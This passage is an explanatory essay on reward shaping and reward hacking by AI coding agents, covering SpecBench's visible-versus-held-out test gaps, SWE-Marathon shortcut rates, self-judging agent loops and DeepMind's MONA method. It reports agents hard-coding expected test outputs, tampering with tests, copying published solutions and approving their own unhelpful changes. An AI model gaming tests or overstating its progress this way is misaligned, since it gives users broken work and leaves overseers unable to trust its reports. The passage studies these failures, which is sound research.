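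Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding toward its goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point.

Klassen's simplified version has four positions in a row before the goal. Each move loses 1 point, except that the move into the goal earns 100, so a direct ride earns 97. If each of the first three steps forward earns 3 extra points, riding one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can do this forever. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, each of those steps forward still earns 3 extra points, but reversing it loses 3. Going forward and back then loses 2 points in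 total, as it did without the bonus. The direct ride now earns 106, and a ride with one such detour earns 104. Both totals are 9 points higher than without the bonus because the potential at the goal is the same for every route.

A yearly seedling count has the same fault as the bicycle's first bonus. A field office gets credit for planting a mudflat and loses none when the seedlings die, so it can earn the credit again by replanting there the next year. Under the half-credit rule in earned value management, a team gets credit for starting a task. To follow the potential rule, the team would have to lose that credit if the task was still unfinished at the end.

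### Putting a price on the position

The guarantee that the best plan stays the same applies to an agent that counts all its future rewards. A manager who looks only as far as the next review ignores later rewards, so the choice of potential matters a great deal.

One choice of Φ works even then: setting Φ(s) to the true long-run value of position s, which is the most that anyone could still earn from there. A move's combined reward, its ordinary reward R plus the extra reward, is then R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the best available move, R + γΦ(s′) equals Φ(s) on average, so the combined reward averages zero. For any worse move the average is negative. Klassen notes that the best future total is then zero from every position. Later rewards therefore give no reason to prefer one position to another, and an agent that picks the move with the highest immediate combined reward at each stage follows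 the best long-run plan.

The ten-stage program shows how this works. Moving all of a stage's effort from output to foundations costs K units of output and leaves 0.4 × K more in the foundations. It is worth doing if a unit of foundations will produce more than 2.5 units of output later. Working backward from the end gives these values:

| At the end of stage | Value of one unit of foundations | Best use of that stage |
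|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.35 | Foundations |
| 4 | 4.25 | Foundations |
| 6 | 2.95 | Foundations |
| 7 | 2.44 | Output |
| 9 | 1.00 | Output |
| 10 | 0 | Output |

The best plan spends the first six stages on the foundations and the last four on output. It produces 8.81 units, almost twice as much as either manager, and still leaves the foundations at 1.22. But it has no output at any of the first six reviews, so reviewers who counted only output would probably cancel it.

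Now suppose the stage-one milestone also credits foundations at 7.35 per unit and subtracts the program's starting value of 8.81. A manager who builds foundations scores 7.35 × 1.2 − 8.81, or about zero. A manager who goes for output scores 1 + 7.35 × 0.8 − 8.81, or about −1.9. The manager can choose correctly without foresight, because the credit for foundations already includes their value to later stages.

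Including the foundations in a milestone may have no effect. If each unit of foundations earns a fixed credit of 2, a manager who looks one stage ahead would still put everything into output and run the foundations down to 0.11. If the credit is fixed at 3, the same manager would build foundations for all ten stages and never produce anything. The credit does not have to be exact, but it has to be above 2.5 for the first six stages and below 2.5 after that.

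Whether managing by milestones weakens a long program therefore depends largely on whether the milestones account for the condition each stage leaves the program in. NASA's flight count would have come closer to measuring this if NASA had subtracted the cost of the spare parts each launch used up, though the count would still have left out the damaged seals.

Somebody has to estimate these values without knowing the future. Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates on a simulated agent that had to collect numbered flags in order. They based the potential on the number of flags collected and the approximate number of steps remaining. Such estimates are easy to make in a small grid where the designer knows the rules. In a forest or a space program, the estimate might come from a model or from an overseer who can judge far ahead. Either estimate would be another proxy, and a manager whose bonus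 depended on it would have a reason to make the foundations look better than they were.

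## Do AI agents pass the tests and miss the specification?

To check whether an AI agent's program meets its specification, researchers give the agent one set of tests to work toward and keep a second set hidden. They can compare the results within hours, whereas a ministry that plants mangroves waits years to compare its seedling count with the forest. In experiments published in spring 2026, agents passed nearly all the tests they could see, but on large programs they often failed many of the hidden ones. Most of these failures seem to have occurred because parts of the program did not work together. Fewer came from deliberate cheating, although some AI models tried it often.

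### One specification and two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents 30 programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification, a skeleton of unfinished code and visible tests, 59 on average, that the agent could run as it worked. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware.

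Each visible test checks one feature. In the database task, one test joins two tables and another groups rows. The held-out tests, which average 93 per task, combine features as a real user would, perhaps by joining two tables and grouping the result in one query. According to Zhao and colleagues, these tests add no new requirements because the specification already covers every combination. Each task's reference solution passes both sets of tests.

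The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as a program's score on the visible tests minus its score on the held-out tests. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points. The name implies that the agent gamed the tests, but an agent may also fail the held-out tests because it cannot write a better program. A small gap does not show that a program is good. Some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

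The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and versions of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. A search program had each agent revise its code repeatedly and decided which version to build on. In about 2,000 runs, the agents' scores on the visible tests were close to the maximum almost everywhere. Their held-out scores varied widely, and the worst results came from the largest tasks:

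| | Tasks under 10,000 lines | Tasks over 25,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 9 | 8 |
| Average size of the reference solution | 5,100 lines | 45,600 lines |
| Average number of visible tests | 53 | 54 |
| Largest gap in any run | 21 points | 100 points |

A gap of 100 points means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. For a more typical bad result, the researchers looked at the 90th percentile, the gap that one run in ten exceeded. This gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the task. The trend had an R² of 0.21, so size accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Some small tasks had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some large ones divided easily into parts.

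Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features, as in Wang and Huang's theorem about agents with many tools, and the visible tests cover none of these interactions. But the large tasks also had about as many visible tests as the small ones, so they had roughly one test for every 840 lines instead of one for every 100. A large program with proportionately more tests might have a smaller gap. The 2,000 runs also covered only 30 tasks, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of size than runs on 2,000 different tasks would be.

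Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test scores. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. No model closed the gap completely. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points across the three search programs the researchers used.

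### A database and a compiler

On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of operation. One such database passed all the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. It could join a table of employees to a table of departments and could group rows, but when a query required both, the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had added. Zhao and colleagues think this happens when an agent works through tests of single features and never builds the shared structure that the features need. They do not regard it as deliberate gaming.

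The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. An agent running GPT-5.2-Codex worked out what each visible test program should produce and stored the answers. Its "compiler" looked up those answers instead of translating the code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected for higher visible scores, so it chose the 2,900-line table of answers, which scored 44 points higher. A ministry that renews the contracts of its fastest planters makes the same mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as one of compression, in which a simple score can be the same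 for a valid proof and a fabricated one.

### Adding more tests

An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues did this, leaving the held-out tests unchanged, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests.

On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers say this happened because the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. A gap can also shrink because the visible score falls, which could easily happen once the visible tests get harder. The held-out scores would therefore be better evidence of improvement.

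Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second C compiler, 186,000 lines long, for a separate project with continuous human supervision and far more tests. The finished compiler passed all of that project's tests, a standard collection of more than 900 programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 points for agents working without supervision on the same task, but the two projects differed in too many ways to show how much the supervision helped.

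The supervised compiler failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all the failures were among 61 tests that contained invalid programs, such as one that declared the same variable twice. A compiler should reject such programs, but this one accepted them. Every program in the collection of 900 was valid, so neither the model nor its supervisor got any warning from the test results.

These 61 tests check a separate requirement of the C language, whereas the visible tests on this task cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly and rejected nothing would still have a gap of about 20 points between its visible and held-out scores. The gap therefore partly measures requirements that the visible tests left out, as well as features that failed when combined.

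### Repeated optimization

In SpecBench, continuing the search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew in the later steps.

The same group studied this more directly in an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they include as an appendix. Agents running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps trying to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The 43 kernels were of a kind used to train AI models. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers also measured how fast a complete AI model trained with the new kernel, but the agents could not see this result.

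The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the real improvements came in the early steps and that later steps increasingly exploited the measure.

However, the study defines reward hacking very broadly, counting every kernel that ran faster by itself without speeding up training. This can happen without cheating. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of the total, which ordinary variation in the timings could hide. The difference can also widen without any harm to training, because more kernels have become faster by step 100 than by step 10. The study is good evidence that visible gains increasingly failed to carry over to the real task, but it does not establish how many of those gains came from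 cheating.

The researchers also asked the agents to review their own records for signs of reward hacking. When agents did this after every improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten tasks that involved designing algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. Reviews triggered at random also had inconsistent results. They helped on the kernel tasks when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one, but not when the chance was 10% or 20%, so part of the apparent benefit may be luck.

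### Attempted shortcuts in longer tasks

Test scores alone don't show how often agents cheat, so researchers also have to read what the agents did. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to help them do this for 1,300 runs on *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark released in June. Its 20 tasks would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They include building a workplace chat service and rewriting a large system in another programming language. The researchers tested 13 combinations of AI model and agent software, including versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

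Agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of the runs and on 15 of the 20 tasks. They stored expected answers, interfered with the tests or passed off existing software as their own. In 132 runs (about 10%), the submitted work contained a shortcut clear enough to count as a deliberate bypass of the tests. None of these submissions earned any reward. Before releasing the benchmark, its designers told other agents to look for ways to cheat and fixed 12 weaknesses those agents found.

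GPT-5.5 submitted such a shortcut in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. The strongest models were at both ends of this range, so a model's strength does not predict whether it will cheat.

Desai and colleagues also classified 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks by their main cause:

| Cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
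|---|---|
| Faulty work | 41.6% |
| Ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| Stopped too early | 7.6% |
| Tested its own work poorly | 4.0% |

These shares suggest that agents failed much more often from inability than from cheating. The method counted a run as reward hacking if it contained any evidence of cheating, even if the work was also faulty, which tends to raise that share. But the judge could not detect agents that fitted their code to the visible tests without leaving a trace, which tends to lower it. SpecBench can detect the result of such fitting, but not the intention behind it.

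Agents could also miss a requirement even after testing their work at length. One agent ran 34,212 of its own checks with no failures and confidently submitted its program. The program then failed the official tests, partly because they included invalid inputs that the agent's checks had wrongly accepted. In another run, a chat service passed all the automatic checks of its internal functions, but an AI agent that opened it in a browser found that users could not get past the registration window.

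### How much of the gap is cheating?

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs behind their gaps and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the faulty programs had features that failed together or mishandled unusual cases. Weaker models had more features that failed together and fewer genuine solutions, as we would expect if inability is an important cause. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* notes a similar problem in its own experiments, where a weak check and a strong one can give different results because the weak check passed a program with an unintentional bug.

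The experiment with added tests helps separate inability from a lack of incentive. If an agent sees tests of combined features and still cannot pass them, it probably lacks the skill. This seems to be the case for the compiler and the tasks where the gap hardly changed. On the database task, showing the tests removed most of the gap, so the agent could probably have combined the features already but had no visible test that required it.

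The database is harder to classify as gaming in the usual sense. Its specification stated that users would combine features, so a human programmer who read it and delivered separate parts could easily have seen the problem. The finished code doesn't show whether the agent noticed it.

Agents can also cheat when they are unable to do the work. In one SWE-Marathon run, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for about 25 steps, concluded that it could not finish the job honestly and then planned a way around the tests. In another, GPT-5.5 gave up on part of a compiler after about 500 steps and began producing the outputs needed to pass the visible tests. The shortcut attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest work on the same task.

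Impossible tasks show how a model behaves when it has no honest way to succeed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of a set of impossible coding problems. Telling it not to cheat lowered the rate only to 37.5%. The newer Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% without the instruction and 20% with it. These rates do not carry over to the SpecBench tasks, which have solutions, but they do suggest that cheating could become more common when a task is too hard for the model.

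Models sometimes take shortcuts even on tasks they could do honestly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, 237 of those results held up, so the model could apparently do about two thirds of the copied work itself. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Cursor, which makes coding software, points out that finding information online is a legitimate part of some tasks but makes a score misleading when the aim is to measure whether an agent can solve the problem itself.

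A gap can also come from faulty tests. Dan and colleagues revised a set of 731 tasks in which an agent must fix or extend an existing software project and held-out tests check the result. They repaired or removed 480 of the tasks. In 141 of those 480, the main fault was that the tests depended on something the instructions did not mention. In one task, agents followed the instructions and reported a name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". OpenAI had separately estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken.

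If SpecBench has similar faults, its gaps overstate the damage from gaming. Its reference solutions do not rule out such faults, because a solution can pass a test that depends on an unstated requirement if its programmer happened to make the expected choice. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the damage from gaming that the tests can detect, and the researchers' inspection suggests the true figure is well below it.

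### Results from newer models

SpecBench reports gaps for GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and their contemporaries. Developers have released much stronger models since the spring, and these may do considerably better, but nobody seems to have published SpecBench results for them.

On smaller jobs they already pass nearly everything. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues reported these results on the 642 tasks that remained after their repairs, and on a subset of 51 hard ones:

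| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |

The agents could not see the tests or reach the internet, and the researchers graded each solution in a clean copy of the project, so the shortcuts the researchers knew about would not have worked. A model that passes 99.4% of tasks on held-out tests can have almost no gap. But in these tasks the agents changed part of a project whose overall structure already existed, while the agents in SpecBench had to create that structure, and most of them failed at it.

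Evidence on larger jobs is harder to compare. Mercor (2026), a company that tests AI models, extended SWE-Marathon in August with 12 tasks that involve building complete products. GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean pass rate of 74% on these tasks, while no model reached 30% on the original benchmark. Most of the difference must come from the tasks or the scoring, because GPT-5.5 scored 73% on the new tasks and was among the models that stayed below 30% on the old ones.

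A stricter standard can still reveal a large gap and change which model looks best. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) compares the share of tasks that models solved in July with the share they solved in a well-designed way. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% by the basic standard but only 15.9% when design also counted. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer by the basic standard (46.5%) but more by the stricter one (29.1%). Design is partly judged by taste, so a program that fails the stricter standard may still meet its specification.

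Agents also have trouble turning a specification into tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (October 2026), four coding agents wrote checks to test whether a program met its written specification. None produced reliable checks on more than 63% of the tasks. Their checks often tested for things the specification did not require, or copied the behavior of an example program the researchers had shown them. A developer who relied on such checks could reject a correct program because it differed from the example.

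## Does an AI agent's work decay as it builds on its own earlier stages?

Most tests of coding agents check a single change the agent makes to an existing project. They cannot show whether an agent's work decays over many stages, because other people designed the project and the agent never builds on its own code. SpecBench had agents write whole programs, but from a specification that never changed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) finds that tests starting from developers' code overstate what agents can sustain on their own.

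When researchers made agents extend their own programs stage by stage, the code usually became more tangled. But how tangled it was hardly predicted which stages an agent would fail, so decay may not be the main reason the agents did badly.

### A program that keeps growing

SlopCodeBench is a benchmark of 36 programming problems, up from 18 originally. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a small program. At each later one, it must extend its own code to meet new requirements. Every checkpoint starts in a fresh session, so the agent's only record of its earlier work is the files it left behind.

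According to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which hosts the public leaderboard, the specifications describe only how the program should behave from the outside, so the agent decides how to organize the code. It sees a few examples of correct output but never the tests.

In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files, and at the second it has to handle two more languages. The third adds searches by structure, in which a pattern such as "print($X)" matches any call to the print function, whatever is inside the parentheses. Later checkpoints add automatic corrections and more languages.

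A tool that treats files as plain text can pass the first two checkpoints, but the third requires a structural search, for which the tool must analyze the code. In early trials, almost every agent passed the first two checkpoints and none passed a later one. An agent that had written a separate function for each kind of search could have added the structural search as one more. In one run, the agent put every kind of search into the same function, which by the fifth checkpoint was 117 lines long and contained nearly all the decisions in the program.

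The benchmark measures this kind of decay in two ways. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. A function's complexity is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one, and its "mass" is that complexity multiplied by the square root of the number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

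Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 4. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, so the total is 160 and erosion is zero. The agent then adds a 100-line function with a complexity of 30, which has a mass of 30 × √100 = 300. Erosion rises to 300/460, or 0.65.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns. One such pattern is code that compares two numbers to find the smaller one instead of using the language's built-in function.

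### How fast the code decayed

None of the 15 agents tested on the benchmark solved any problem from beginning to end. The average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent first used a standard library to read the user's options, then replaced it with its own code, which handled seven options in seven nearly identical passages.

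For comparison, the designers measured 473 open-source Python projects written mostly by people, using up to 30 saved versions of each:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
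| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human code decayed too, but more slowly and somewhat less often. However, the steps are not equivalent. An agent's step always added new features to a young program, while a human step covered the changes between consecutive sampled versions of a project that people were still maintaining. The sample would therefore miss projects that had become too tangled to maintain. A fairer comparison would have programmers work through the same 36 problems.

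The designers also told three of the agents to avoid specific bad habits, such as oversized functions and heavy nesting. Averaged over whole runs, this lowered erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%. In their summary, the designers report a smaller improvement at the start, of up to a third. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion on average than the human projects.

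But the code still decayed at about the same rate from its better starting point, except for GPT-5.4's code, which improved. The instructions also lowered the agents' strictest test score by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Asking them to plan before writing affected the code less and lowered the score by 3.6 points.

Repeatedly asking an AI model to clean up its code seems to help mainly the first time. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), five models received one such request after another, and most of the improvement came in the first pass. Later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, with no matching gain in quality.

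### Does the tangle matter?

Erosion is itself a proxy, and on SlopCodeBench it was a poor predictor of the next checkpoint's pass rate and cost. Its correlation with pass rate was −0.02. Its correlation with cost was 0.17, so tangled code tended to cost slightly more to extend. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 for pass rate and 0.50 for cost.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of their code as they worked. On SlopCodeBench, they revised 87% to 94% of the flagged functions, and the feedback lowered erosion. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, even in a comparison group that received reminders. If those figures are on the same scale as the benchmark's, agents can avoid most of this decay when someone draws their attention to it.

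Simpler code did not necessarily work, though. The same paper attributes many failures to misread specifications, logic errors or missed edge cases in code that was already simple. It adds that these programs are orders of magnitude smaller than those agents may eventually maintain, so the harm from tangled code may not show yet.

### Why the top score has hardly moved

Of the 15 agents the designers tested, GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with 32 checkpoints (16.3%). The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

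Scores on other coding tests were much higher. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its runs on a set of tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Its strict score on SlopCodeBench was 13.3%. Endor Labs, a software security company, found that GPT-6 Astra's code worked on 82.1% of the company's tasks, but only 34.1% of the solutions passed the security tests.

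Strict scoring is part of the reason. A checkpoint counts only if the agent has also solved all the earlier ones, so missing one detail at the start can mean no credit for the entire problem. Suppose a problem has five checkpoints and an agent has the same independent chance of passing each one. With a 30% chance, its average strict score is 9%. Raising the chance to 40% lifts the score only to 13%, while a 90% chance gives 74%. Real progress can therefore barely change the score until an agent is quite reliable.

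Snorkel AI also reports two more lenient scores. The isolated score ignores earlier checkpoints, and the core score requires only the tests of a checkpoint's main functions:

| Score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Isolated | 28.1% | 31.6% | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Core | 66.8% | 69.4% | 74.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

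The best isolated score rose by only four points, so strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The large gap between the core and isolated scores suggests that agents usually got the main functions right but missed something less obvious. Agents cannot see this benchmark's tests, so they have to think of the edge cases themselves. In a typical one-off task, an existing project gives them more guidance.

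Some of the hidden tests may also depend on choices that the specifications do not mention, as many did in SWE-Bench Pro before its repairs. This would cap every agent's score and might explain why the best models from different companies score so similarly. Only an audit of the tests could settle the question.

The three-checkpoint gain between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is also too small to mean much. Changing the effort setting made a bigger difference for GPT-6 Sol, which solved 30 checkpoints at medium effort and only 26 at the highest.

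Weaker models have improved a great deal on the same problems. With the same agent software, the core score rose from 20.4% for the Chinese model GLM 5.1 to 66.3% for its successor, GLM 5.3, and the strict score rose from 5.6% to 12.2%. GLM 5.3 also completed 50 of 63 runs on the Rails tasks, eight more than its predecessor (Ruby on Rails, 2026). SlopCodeBench can therefore measure progress, even though the leading models have made little on it.

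Code quality among the top models has changed unevenly. GPT-6 Astra's code was less repetitive than GPT-5.5's but no better organized. Its verbosity was 0.16, half that of GPT-5.5 and slightly below the human average, while its erosion was 0.56, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5.

### Drift without gaming

The agents never saw the tests, so they could not have fitted their code to them. The standard instructions told them to satisfy the current specification and nothing more, and they did not know what the next checkpoint would require. The quickest way to satisfy a specification is often to add another branch to an existing function, which can harm the program's future without the agents intending it.

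This is metric drift from attending to one stage at a time. A pass at the eighth checkpoint counts the same as a pass at the first, although the code is usually in worse condition by then. The pattern resembles the ten-stage model, in which a manager met each stage's target by neglecting the foundations. That neglect reduced everything the modeled program could produce later, but SlopCodeBench has not shown that tangled code has the same effect. The agents also failed most checkpoints under strict scoring, so this is not a clear case of hollowing out a program while meeting its targets.

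### When the agent judges its own progress

SlopCodeBench's agents received no test results as they worked. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) studied what happens when a long-running agent also decides for itself whether each stage succeeded.

In one experiment, an AI agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access estimated the number of signups from the page's features, such as its size and the number of steps in the signup process. In each run, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep each change: the agent itself, a stronger AI model that read the files and was told to be critical, or the simulator. There were three six-cycle runs with each evaluator, or 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but estimated signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

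The website started with about 33 signups. The averages for the three arrangements were:

| Who decided | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

When the agent judged itself, it lost 19% of its peak gain in signups. In one run, it raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and writing a clearer page. It then added customer testimonials and similar material, and signups fell to 91. In judging its own work, the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

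The stronger model was more selective, but it still accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. It had access to the page's size but not to how much that size mattered to the simulated visitors. Park and Choi tested this explanation with a second task, in which success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page. On that task the stronger model made no mistakes, but half of the changes the agent approved in its own work still achieved nothing.

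The zero in the table follows from the rules, since the simulator accepted only changes that raised its own count. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose to make the simulated visitors react. The contrast between the two tasks is better evidence, because the same evaluator failed only when it had no access to the result that mattered.

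Even the simulator was a proxy. It rewarded the agent for removing a step in which new users confirmed their email addresses, although the stronger model had sensibly objected that this would bring in unverified signups.

### When explicit subgoals help

Dividing a long task into stages can also help an agent reach the final goal. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a place on a map or copying a software project. The agents most often failed by getting stuck partway and repeating the same actions, which accounted for 42% to 49% of the failures of the models they examined.

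The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro break each task into subgoals and check at every step which ones it had completed. Its success rate on 165 tasks rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks. The agent improved most on the software site GitLab and did slightly worse on Reddit.

In a second experiment, they trained a smaller model, Gemma 3, with extra rewards for progress through the subgoals. It succeeded on 43.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.1% when the same model was trained with a leading method that didn't use subgoals. The extra reward was proportional to the change in estimated progress, so the agent lost reward when its estimated progress fell. This is a looser version of the potential rule, without its exact guarantee.

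The subgoals were useful but imperfect signs of success. When Wang and colleagues checked them against finished runs, 79% of the runs that met every subgoal had achieved the final goal, and the other 21% had failed. About 40% of the successful runs had skipped at least one subgoal, so requiring an agent to complete every subgoal would have ruled out some successful routes.

These agents had two advantages over those in SlopCodeBench. They knew the final goal from the start, so they could choose subgoals that led toward it. In training, they also received a separate reward for completing the whole task, and the researchers based the progress signal only on successful runs. The reward and the progress signal both depended on tasks short enough for an automatic check to judge the final result during training.

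## Does training AI on short steps protect the long-run goal?

Nobody can judge the result of a decades-long program while an agent is still in training, so a developer could reward each step by itself instead. Some safety researchers would prefer this even if longer training were possible, because an agent that isn't rewarded for the later consequences of its actions has no trained incentive to set up a long scheme. The drawback is that it also has no trained incentive to care whether its steps serve the program's long-run goal.

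*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed answer to this problem, a training method from Google DeepMind. The method trains an agent one step at a time, while an overseer gives extra credit for steps that look useful for the future. In small experiments, it prevented hacks that ordinary training produced, but the hacking returned when the credit depended on actual results. The foresight therefore has to come from the overseer's judgment and can be no better than that judgment.

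### The case for a short horizon

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards as well as immediate ones. This is how an agent learns to sacrifice a chess piece to win the game, and it can also lead an agent to weaken a check long before the agent has to pass it.

Suppose an agent runs the mangrove program and decides in its first year how the ministry will count surviving trees. If the ministry counts only the trees near villages, where people look after them, the agent's scores will be higher for years. Ordinary training would reinforce the decision to count this way. Training on only the first year's reward would not, because the decision brings no reward that year.

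Farquhar and colleagues use the term "multi-step reward hacking" for cases where the reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough by itself. It can be hard to detect because each step may look harmless, and an early step can damage the check that would have exposed a later one.

The plan may also be too strange for people to evaluate. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the AI system AlphaGo made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when a milestone is flawed, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

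A short horizon removes the incentive for such plans, but it does not protect the long-run goal. In the ten-stage model, the manager who looked only one stage ahead ran down the foundations without any such plan.

### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and myopic here means short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected total of

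r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward enters the sum.

The mangrove agent's choice of survey shows the difference. The numbers are invented, and there is no discounting:

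| | Count trees everywhere | Count trees near villages |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Later rewards | 6 | 10 |
| Overseer's approval | 5 | 1 |
| Total under ordinary training | 6 | 10 |
| Total under MONA | 5 | 1 |

Ordinary training favors the misleading survey, while MONA favors the honest one. If the reward did not include the overseer's approval, one-step training would favor neither. MONA works here even if the overseer does not suspect a trick, as long as they see no reason why counting fewer trees would help the forest.

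MONA's approval should reflect how the overseer thinks an action will affect the goal, rather than how much reward the action will lead to. This deliberately differs from the credit for foundations in the ten-stage model, which is the true long-run value of the position a step leads to. If the reward is flawed, that value includes reward from hacking, which is why the misleading survey is worth 10 in the example.

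Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can gain by influencing its current situation, its immediate reward or the overseer's approval, but not by influencing later situations or rewards. An ordinary agent can gain by influencing all of its later rewards. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer.

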